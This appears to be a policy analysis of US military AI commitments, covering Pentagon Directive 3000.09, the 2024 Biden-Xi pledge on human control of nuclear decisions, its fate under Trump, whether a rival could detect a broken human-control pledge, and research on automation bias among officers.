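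*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last two days from a treaty campaigner's point of view. By Thursday evening delegates had put square brackets, which mark disputed wording, around every operative part of the proposal. On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", but few people in the room seemed to know what that was. Under the draft at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states would still negotiate an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia would accept neither that phrase nor the word "negotiate". Its head of delegation had reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. By 3:30 a.m. the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

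Under the final decision, a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss chairman, Julien Thöni, called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the result, and Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy" (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

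The change of American president probably made little difference to the outcome in Geneva. Russia alone could have blocked a treaty mandate, and several endorsers of the Declaration were also glad to avoid binding rules. Opposition to a treaty has been the most stable of the positions the United States held on military AI in 2024.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Unlike the Declaration, the Pentagon's directive gives orders to officers and engineers. Its central rule requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define the phrase. American officials have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon, the target and the place.

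An officer can exercise human judgment in this sense without approving every shot. For example, an officer might send a drone to circle over a ten-kilometre square of desert for one hour and destroy any air-defence radar that switches on. Nobody approves the attack on a particular radar, but the officer has chosen the area, the hour and the kind of target, knowing what else is in the square. The Pentagon can count that as judgment over the use of force. If the square contained a town, the same order might not be appropriate.

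Other rules require an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else to stop or ask an operator. Engineers must test it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to confuse it, and its controls must be clear to trained users.

In the senior review, three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before the Pentagon starts formal development and again before it fields the weapon. The under secretary for policy and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

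Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the review, including semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised defences that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a human could react. The deputy secretary may also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The Pentagon does not publish its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how often officials hold them, refuse a weapon or waive the process.

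The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, including most decision-support software. Software that recommends a target to an officer needs no senior review, even if the officer nearly always accepts its advice. This exclusion has become more important as armed forces have come to rely on such software. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* mentions reports that Anthropic's AI model Claude helped to organise 1,000 American attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

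*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the American think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. That change would bring far more of today's military AI under the directive.

### Three presidents and a routine renewal

Ash Carter, Obama's deputy defence secretary, signed the directive on 21 November 2012. The Pentagon under Trump made one minor amendment in May 2017 and did not change the substance during the rest of his first term. Pentagon rules call for officials to reissue or cancel directives after about ten years, so Biden's appointees had to review it.

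The Pentagon's 2023 update kept nearly all of its directive on autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the update, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive's "fundamental approach" remained sound. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the new text, which took effect on 25 January 2023, according to the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The new text refers to AI much more than the original did. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the update also created a working group to help senior officials with their reviews.

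By January 2025 the directive had survived two changes of party in the White House, in 2017 and 2021. This is weaker evidence of durability than it seems, because the directive required so little of each administration. It does not ban any particular weapon, and a service that wants an autonomous one can get it by completing the tests and obtaining three signatures. The armed forces also have their own reasons to avoid weapons that malfunction, since the people nearest a faulty drone are often their own soldiers.

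### The order to rewrite it

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon released an AI strategy. According to Just Security, it mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". The strategy permits the armed forces "any lawful use" of AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered officials to write that standard into contracts, so that suppliers could not impose narrower limits.

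"Any lawful use" is a lower standard than the directive's. American law does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve a strike. The rule about human judgment is Pentagon policy, which Pentagon officials can change. Both standards applied in early 2026, so officers still had to follow the directive. But if the Pentagon removed the directive's safeguards, the law of war would be the only general limit left.

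Trump ordered the rewrite on 5 June 2026, in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. He gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. The stated aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, who quoted the memorandum in a letter to Hegseth.

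Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also raised a risk that the usual debate about ethics leaves out, which is that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally restricts or closes American bases. By this argument, the safeguards serve American military power as well as foreign civilians, and even a president who cares only about winning should keep them. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. About a week after he wrote, NOTUS reported that he had heard nothing.

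A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the department was ensuring "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and cited the directive in support. The statement goes further than the directive. "In the loop" usually means that a person must approve each attack, which the Pentagon has never required of autonomous weapons. The official may have meant something looser, since it is unclear which decisions count as "critical". Still, a rival that took the statement literally would expect more restraint than the armed forces' own rules require.

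Horowitz, now out of government, was less worried than Gallego. He told NOTUS that he trusted the armed forces to want reliable weapons and that the 2023 text could already adapt to new technology. The two men disagree about whether the military's self-interest is a sufficient safeguard. It probably is for a weapon that might hit its own side. It is a weaker safeguard against mistakes that harm foreign civilians, and weaker still when commanders are short of time and want a new weapon before the enemy has one.

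The revision was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions instead of starting again. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, three months after the deadline, and the latest public text is the one from January 2023. The new rules may be late, or officials may have issued them without making them public. A law Biden signed in December 2023 requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change to the directive within 30 days, so legislators should learn of a secret revision, although the public and foreign governments might not.

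Meanwhile the organisation that would use the weapons has moved faster than the rules. On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank in normal use (Oliverio 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). It is meant to get new technology to the forces sooner than the Pentagon's purchasing system allows. An internal memo setting near-term deadlines for the command became public on 2 December (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

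The 2023 directive does not forbid such a command. But the command makes the old rules a greater hindrance to the armed forces, because the senior review slows down the weapons the command exists to field.

### The Senate's attempt to make it law

Five days after Trump's memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the yearly defence bill for 2027. The committee included rules on autonomous weapons that the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes in detail. They would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and add requirements that give the phrase more content:

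- Human operators must be able to supervise the weapon, step in, and end an attack.
- A fail-safe must allow manual control.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon must keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The bill would also make the existing review process a legal requirement and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. NOTUS reports that it would bar the armed forces from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, a rule that would cover some software the directive leaves out.

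The text came largely from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, but the Republican majority accepted it into the main draft, perhaps partly because it does little to restrain the armed forces. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The committee left out a stricter proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand to ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons.

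Enforcement also looks doubtful. The bill makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that these weapons work in realistic conditions, but the administration had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

Putting commitments into law would still make a difference. The 1992 law banning landmine exports outlasted every reversal of landmine policy. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by passing a law that puts humans at the centre of decisions to use force. In June the defence bill had not yet reached the Senate floor. Its AI provisions will become law only if they get through the Senate and then through talks with the House of Representatives, where negotiators often drop clauses. Those talks usually produce a final text near the end of the year.

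### Why the directive has outlasted the Declaration

| Test | Political Declaration | Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| Words | No sign of withdrawal, but officials no longer promote it | The 2023 text is the latest public version, and officials still cite it |
| Machinery | Plenary and working groups stopped in 2025 | Senior review still required in the public text, but its use is secret |
| Conduct | Mixed: legal duties remain, but testing faces deep cuts | No known breach, and few outsiders could detect one |
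| Outcome | Lapsed | Kept for now, with a rewrite on order |

Both commitments required little of the armed forces, the United States never received a matching promise from China or Russia for either, and foreign governments could not verify either one. These shared features therefore can't explain why one commitment ended and the other continued.

Who needed the commitment probably matters more. A Pentagon programme manager who wants an autonomous weapon approved needs the directive, because it sets out the steps and protects the people who followed them if something goes wrong. Nobody in the armed forces needed the Declaration in the same way. It depended on diplomats organising meetings, and in 2025 the new administration had no interest in those meetings.

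Partisanship is another possible reason. Biden's administration wrote the Declaration, and Vice-President Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, had promoted it in a speech in London. Obama's administration wrote the directive, but Trump had left it in place throughout his first term. Its title is also so obscure that cancelling it would have won few votes.

Two cases are too few to separate these explanations. The comparison is also limited because the directive, unlike a pledge, is an instruction from the Pentagon to its own staff, and the United States has never promised another country that it will keep the directive in place. Foreign governments can read it as evidence of how American forces are likely to behave, but they have no grounds for complaint if it changes.

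Trump's instruction to review the directive every year could make it less useful even as evidence of US policy. The original text stood for ten years with one minor amendment, so a foreign planner could assume that last year's rules still applied. A yearly review gives Pentagon officials a reason to maintain the directive, but it also gives them regular opportunities to loosen it.

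## Did the 2024 US–China pledge on human control of nuclear weapons carry over?

Unlike the Political Declaration and the Pentagon's directive, the Lima statement came with a matching promise from a rival. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump inherited the US commitment two months later, and his administration does not appear to have withdrawn or repeated it. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced what sounds like a much broader promise, about military decisions in general, but China's account of the same meeting omits it.

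### How the promise shrank before Lima

The United States, Britain and France made the earliest joint version of this pledge in 2022, in a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep "human control and involvement" for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". Because the promise covers informing decisions as well as executing them, the three governments would have to keep people involved even if software sorted radar tracks and warned a president of incoming missiles.

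In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly urged China and Russia to match the three-power pledge. Twelve days later American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their first intergovernmental talks on AI, which produced no joint statement.

In September 2024 China refused to endorse the closing text of the Seoul summit on military AI, mainly because of its nuclear passage, which repeated the 2022 formula almost word for word. Two months later, in Lima, Xi accepted a much shorter formula, "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". NHPR reported that China had never said this before.

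The Lima wording covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the actions that inform that decision or carry it out, and it drops the word "involvement". These omissions may be why China could accept it. If China is moving towards launch-on-warning, its leaders have good reason to want software that interprets the warning. Such software would breach the 2022 formula if it worked without human involvement, but it would not breach the Lima wording as long as a person gave the order.

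The setting may have mattered as much as the wording. In Seoul, China would have been one of more than 60 countries endorsing language that three Western powers had written. In Lima, Xi was dealing only with Biden, and he told him that treating each other as equals was one of the lessons of the past four years.

### What each government wrote down

The White House account, published on the day of the meeting, included the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons and another in which the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), included the sentence on nuclear weapons but nothing about military AI.

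About three and a half hours later, the ministry's spokesperson published a second text, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which contained both points in nearly the same words as the American account. Anyone who read only the first Chinese text would have concluded that Beijing had agreed to less.

The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, and only its place in a paragraph about AI shows its purpose. A future leader who found it inconvenient could argue that it merely restated the obvious point that people, not machines, have the authority to order a nuclear strike. The text also does not specify which human must be in control, how much time that person should have, or whether approving a computer's recommendation is enough.

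Both governments knew that the United States was about to change presidents. According to the White House transcript, Jake Sullivan told reporters that Biden had stressed keeping the two armed forces in contact through the transition. In the same meeting, Xi warned that trust would suffer if Washington said one thing and did another.

### What Trump's administration did with it

Official talks on AI were the first thing to stop. The Geneva talks of May 2024 were the two countries' only official forum on AI, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that they never scheduled a second round after Trump took office. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on AI.

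Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames the staffing of the talks. The American delegation came from the National Security Council and a State Department envoy's office, and the Chinese one came from the foreign ministry's department for North America. Both were made up of generalists, with no technical staff and no authority over advanced AI models, so the arrangement was "a channel, not a process". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that Beijing saw the talks as one pillar of a calmer relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington treated them as a specialised way to manage risk.

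Expertise is probably not the main explanation. The Political Declaration's working group on testing also stopped meeting in 2025. National Security Council staff usually leave with the president who appointed them, and in 2025 the new administration had little interest in talking to China about AI risk. A technical agency might have kept some contact going, but it would still have needed permission to meet the Chinese.

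Biden's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review included a version of the three-power pledge, promising a human "in the loop". The current administration has since gone back to the declaratory policy of 2018, which made no promise about AI. No American official seems to have decided to drop the commitment, but the document that contained it is no longer the administration's policy.

Congress has preserved part of the principle in American law. The defence act that Biden signed in December 2024, a month after Lima, includes a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. This is only a statement of policy, and it is independent of China's promise. The Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would turn it into a prohibition. If the bill passes, a later president could not end American restraint alone, whatever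 happened to the Lima pledge.

Asia Society's mid-2026 paper still called the Lima pledge the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. After about a year and a half in office, the Trump administration had not replaced the pledge or, as far as the public record shows, mentioned it.

### The UN vote and Russia

Both governments had a chance to restate the principle in autumn 2025, when the General Assembly voted on Mexico's resolution about AI in nuclear command systems. The resolution asked nuclear-armed states to adopt and publish policies that keep such systems under human control. No nuclear-armed state supported it, including the United States and China, which had made their pledge in Lima less than a year earlier.

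That vote is weak evidence that either country had changed its mind. Britain and France withheld support too, although they had promised something broader in 2022. The resolution also covered the whole system of command, control and communications, which goes well beyond the decision to fire. Nuclear-armed states rarely let the Assembly tell them how to run their forces. The vote does show that a country can make a promise to one rival without supporting a general rule.

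Russia does not appear to have made any pledge about AI and nuclear weapons. Its published nuclear doctrine comes closest, reserving the decision to use them for the president, but it does not limit what software may do before or after that decision. Soviet engineers also built a system, which Western writers call the Dead Hand, to launch a retaliatory strike if an attack had killed the country's leaders. In most accounts, a few officers in a bunker would still have to take the last step. The Lima wording is loose enough that this might count as human control.

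### Why the talks restarted

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and China's foreign ministry announced a few days later that he and Xi had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Washington issued no parallel statement, as Asia Society noted in its paper. But Trump had told reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had talked about possibly working together on guardrails.

The revival had little to do with nuclear launches. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Fudan University. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee, a specialist on China's economy, traces much of the momentum to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose limited release had raised fears about cyberattacks. Beijing worried that American firms would build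 powerful hacking tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese networks exposed. Rivals can discuss terrorists and criminals more easily than their own arsenals, because neither side has to give anything up.

Xi came to Washington on 24 September. Hours before the two leaders met, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Two days earlier, he had told the UN that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology. Xi said at the White House that the two countries could ensure AI's development was "always under human control" (The Business Times, *'Under human control'*, 2026).

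China published its account of the talks first, reporting that Trump agreed the two countries should maintain dialogue on AI. Late the next evening, the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a communication channel for "SI incidents". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, although most researchers use the term only for systems far more capable than people.

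*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new term "super intelligence". The Chinese text, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes beside the American one, instead refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". The difference does no harm while Trump is president and everyone knows what he means. But a successor who used the term in its ordinary sense could read the American text as covering only machines that may not exist yet.

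### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel work?

The two governments have probably held one round of the dialogue, and there is no public sign that the incident channel works. Both texts from September refer to the "next exchange", which implies an earlier one. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, had reported plans for talks under Bessent that month, the first devoted to AI in Trump's second term. Berkowitz reports that Bessent discussed the channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. The two governments probably count those discussions as the first round.

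The following round was due in November. On 10 November, Bessent said at a gala in New York that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The next day, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported that the dialogue had already launched. But a week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as upcoming. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that a session took place.

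The channel is at an even earlier stage. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own models. Nobody has said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would justify using it, or what the other side should do after an alert. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis comes, which takes more than one meeting.

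Even if the dialogue met often, it would do little for the Lima promise. Bessent runs it because it grew out of the trade negotiations he leads, but the Treasury, which he heads, has no part in nuclear command. Asia Society also expects his small staff to struggle with the number of agencies involved. According to ABC News, the September summit also produced an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications. That work would be a more suitable setting for a promise about launch decisions, but neither government has announced that it will discuss Lima there.

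### What Bessent said on 20 November

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two had reached an understanding about military AI. In the remarks Reuters reported, he described it in three ways.

He began by saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that use the technology. Taken literally, this would go further than any promise the United States has made. American warships carry guns that can fire on incoming missiles without waiting for approval, and the Pentagon's directive allows weapons that choose their own targets. The United States could meet such a promise only if switching on the gun counted as human involvement in everything it did afterwards.

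In the same sentence he narrowed the claim, saying that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". "Major" has no agreed meaning. One drone finding and destroying a truck on its own would presumably not count as a major action, but ten thousand drones doing so might.

Later he said that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". This wording requires human involvement only at the launch. A general who ordered a drone swarm into a province would satisfy it even if software then chose every target for days.

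Neither government appears to have put the agreement in a written statement after the talks, so the only American wording is what Bessent said in a live interview. His exact phrasing would ordinarily deserve less weight, because people often choose words loosely in interviews and he is not responsible for military policy. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

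China's account is much less detailed. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The article does not mention armed forces or nuclear weapons, and it includes no reply on AI from Trump. It reports one agreement, to draw up an action plan for the relationship, but none on AI.

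| Statement | Decisions covered | What humans must do | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Western powers, 2022 | Informing and executing nuclear decisions | Control and be involved | Joint paper |
| Biden and Xi in Lima, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Control | Matching sentences in separate accounts |
| Bessent on Shenzhen, 2026 | Any military decision, or only major ones | Be involved | Television interview |
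| Xinhua on Shenzhen, 2026 | None specified | Keep AI under control | Remark by Xi |

The promise in Bessent's interview covers more than the Lima pledge but requires less of the human. It applies to major military operations, which include nuclear strikes. But Bessent spoke of humans being "involved", where Biden and Xi had spoken of "control". An officer who has ten seconds to confirm a computer's recommendation is involved in the decision but may not control it. If American officials came to treat Shenzhen as a replacement for Lima, the nuclear promise would be weaker than before.

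### Renewed, or forgotten and replaced?

One can reasonably argue that the pledge carried over. Trump rejects AI rules at the UN, but according to his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, he has accepted that humans must take part in military decisions. The idea has therefore passed from a Democratic administration to a Republican one, which the Political Declaration failed to do. Bessent also said that competition over AI would not affect this principle. Trump's administration has agreed to create a dialogue and an incident channel, whereas the Geneva talks met only once under Biden.

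However, Trump's officials don't seem to have publicly connected the new promise to the old one. The talks restarted because of hacking, under a different department and a different name. Bessent presented the understanding as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, and a politician who wants credit for a breakthrough has little reason to mention that a predecessor from the other party reached it first. Presenting the promise as Trump's could help the principle, since his supporters may defend a promise they regard as his, but it would also tie the principle to him, as the Declaration was tied to Biden.

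China's first account of the Lima meeting also left out military AI, but its spokesperson added a sentence about it the same day. China's silence about the military part of the Shenzhen understanding may therefore be less significant than it seems, although no such addition appears to have followed. Xi may have made a general remark about human control that Bessent then described in military terms, or China may have agreed to more than it wanted to publish. Until Beijing comments on the military part, an American official who accused China of breaking the understanding would have no Chinese statement to quote.

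The evidence points more to a lapse on the American side than to a renewal. The Trump administration has not repeated the Lima pledge, and the meetings that might have supported it ended with Biden's term. There is no sign that either country has let software decide on a nuclear launch, so both may well still be keeping the pledge in practice. Keeping it has required no sacrifice from either leader, though, since no president or general secretary is known to want a machine to make that decision. An American official could still renew the stated commitment by confirming that the Lima pledge stands, and the planned action plan would be an obvious place to do so.

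In the model of an inherited promise, each side's restraint depends partly on how likely it thinks the other side's next leader is to keep the pledge. A Chinese planner who has watched one president affirm a pledge and his successor ignore it would reasonably be less confident that the next American promise will outlast the president who makes it, even if American practice has not changed.

China's pledge has not yet been tested by a change of leader, because Xi is still in power, though even he seems to have preferred a more general phrase at the 2026 summits. A successor would find the Lima sentence on human control of nuclear weapons in two texts that the Chinese foreign ministry published in 2024. On the Shenzhen understanding, the successor would find only Xi's remark about keeping AI under human control, and could interpret it however suited the armed forces at the time.

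## Could a rival tell that a human-control pledge had been broken?

A rival usually could not tell, and when it could, it would probably find out late. A strike looks the same from outside whether an officer studied the target for an hour, glanced at it for five seconds or never saw it. Whether the pledge was kept depends on a software setting, or on how much the officer knew and had time to think about. By contrast, both crews know what happened after a collision at sea, and instruments around the world detect a large nuclear test. The evidence of a broken human-control pledge is in logs that no military will share with a rival, because they would also reveal what its sensors can see and how fast it can strike.

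Secrecy also prevents a government that has kept its pledge from proving it. Suppose a rival detects one breach in ten and wrongly accuses one compliant government in ten. A government then faces the same risk of accusation whether it keeps the pledge or breaks it, so that risk does not deter breaches.

### A drone that can switch modes

According to Tan, the American company Anduril's Altius drones can find targets, track them and coordinate a group attack by themselves. Anduril markets them as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can step in. Its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack. The same drones could therefore fly with a human approving every strike, a human watching, or nobody watching.

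If a government that had promised human approval for every strike dropped the requirement, its drones would still leave the same launchers and hit the same kinds of truck. The operators and their commander would know at once, and the manufacturer might know if its engineers had changed the software. The side under attack would have one useful clue, the radio link. If its jammers had cut the link and the drones still hit trucks that had moved since launch, nobody could have approved those attacks as they happened.

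A drone that has lost its link may still be attacking a target a human chose. When Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators picked the targets, and the drones could finish the attack alone if the signal failed. People on the ground could not have told such a drone from one that chose its own target. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones attacking retreating forces in Libya without a data connection. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this, and the public evidence has not settled it.

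Wreckage helps a little, because engineers can examine a captured drone's computer and learn what it could do, but they would still have to work out which mode it was in when it was used. In peacetime there is no wreckage, so a rival has to rely on spies or on what people say. Ross Coffman, a retired American general, told Task & Purpose reporter Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran aim to replace humans with AI while the United States does not. He may be right, but a Chinese general could say the same about the Americans, and an outsider would struggle to check either claim.

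Even a complete log might not show whether the pledge had been broken. Tan imagines a brigade sending a swarm of drones against a group of tanks that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to hide. If the drones then hunt them one by one, it is unclear whether the officer who approved the attack on the group also chose each tank as a target.

### A system that proposes strikes

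Decision-support systems do not fire weapons but combine satellite images, drone video, intercepted messages and other data, then mark and rank possible targets for people to consider. Analysts should then verify the intelligence, lawyers should review the strike and a commander should decide, according to Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*. *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, describes much the same rule in Israel, where only a commander can make the final decision to use force.

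The main American system is Maven, made by the software company Palantir. All the US regional commands use it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an army corps with Maven and twenty people matched a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war with Iran, American forces hit more than 2,000 targets in about a week, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026).

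An outsider could not tell from counting explosions how much human review the targets received, because the same number of strikes is consistent with careful review and with almost none. If one commander approved a thousand targets in turn over the first 24 hours, each would have received an average of about 86 seconds at most. Ten officers working in parallel around the clock could have spent more than 14 minutes on each. Planners had also probably chosen many of the first day's targets long before the war, which could have left more time to review them.

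The most likely breach is gradual. Officers keep approving strikes but stop examining them, because there are too many or their superiors reward speed. No order changes, and every record shows a human approval. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. The pace is still rising. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, describes a system meant to suggest new targets almost immediately.

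The staff in the room are the most likely to notice a broken pledge, and others find out only if one of them talks. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) recounts reports that Israeli officers in Gaza approved some targets in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to check one demographic detail. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such hurried decisions were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept. So even after long investigations by journalists, researchers still disagree about how long the officers spent reviewing targets.

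### Do officers approve whatever the machine proposes?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It leads people to act on wrong advice, or to fail to act because the system gave no alert. A pledge that a human will approve each strike protects very little if officers seldom catch the machine's mistakes.

The most alarming figures come from a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%. Wrong suggestions were probably more common than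 in a good real system, so the figures measure how people react to a bad suggestion, not how often hospitals make such errors.

In two simulations of decisions about whether to kill, a robot gave people random advice about who was an enemy. Their accuracy fell by about 20%, according to *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants were less willing to change a judgment from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests they took the stakes seriously.

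Military volunteers have done better. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets could then change their answer after receiving advice, some of it wrong, from what the researchers described as an AI or a human analyst. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people under 26 from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group in 9.0%, including trials in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

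Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, a pattern the researchers call algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, 236 cadets would produce about 524 trials with advice, close to the 516 the researchers counted. The total therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. Cadets who were already right had no reason to switch, but the count may treat them as having rejected good advice.

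In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed trainee officers in Australia videos of a stranger approaching a patrol and asked them to shoot or hold fire. Some videos carried AI-style labels, some of which were wrong. The labels made no significant difference to the 54 trainees who saw clear video or the 27 who saw blurred video. But the samples may have been too small to show a modest effect, and the trainees could mostly see the gun or phone for themselves, which officers choosing targets from a list usually cannot do.

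The test closest to real targeting used a copy of an actual system. It involved two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, says in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when many civilians might die, and it disappeared when participants saw more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against reading too much into one study.

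*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the same divide in a wider set of studies. Nine studies found automation bias. Four did not, and all four tested experts on work like their own. Most of the strongest evidence came from people recruited online, who had little reason to check the advice.

The claim that officers will approve anything a computer suggests therefore looks too strong. But the military experiments may understate the risk. The cadets spent about twelve minutes on their experiment, while an officer may work with a targeting system for months and find it nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. Their experiment also could not measure mistakes people make because the system did not prompt them.

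Distrust of an automated system can also kill people. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the plane correctly, but the crew overrode the system. The shootdown would still have complied with a pledge that only requires a human to be involved.

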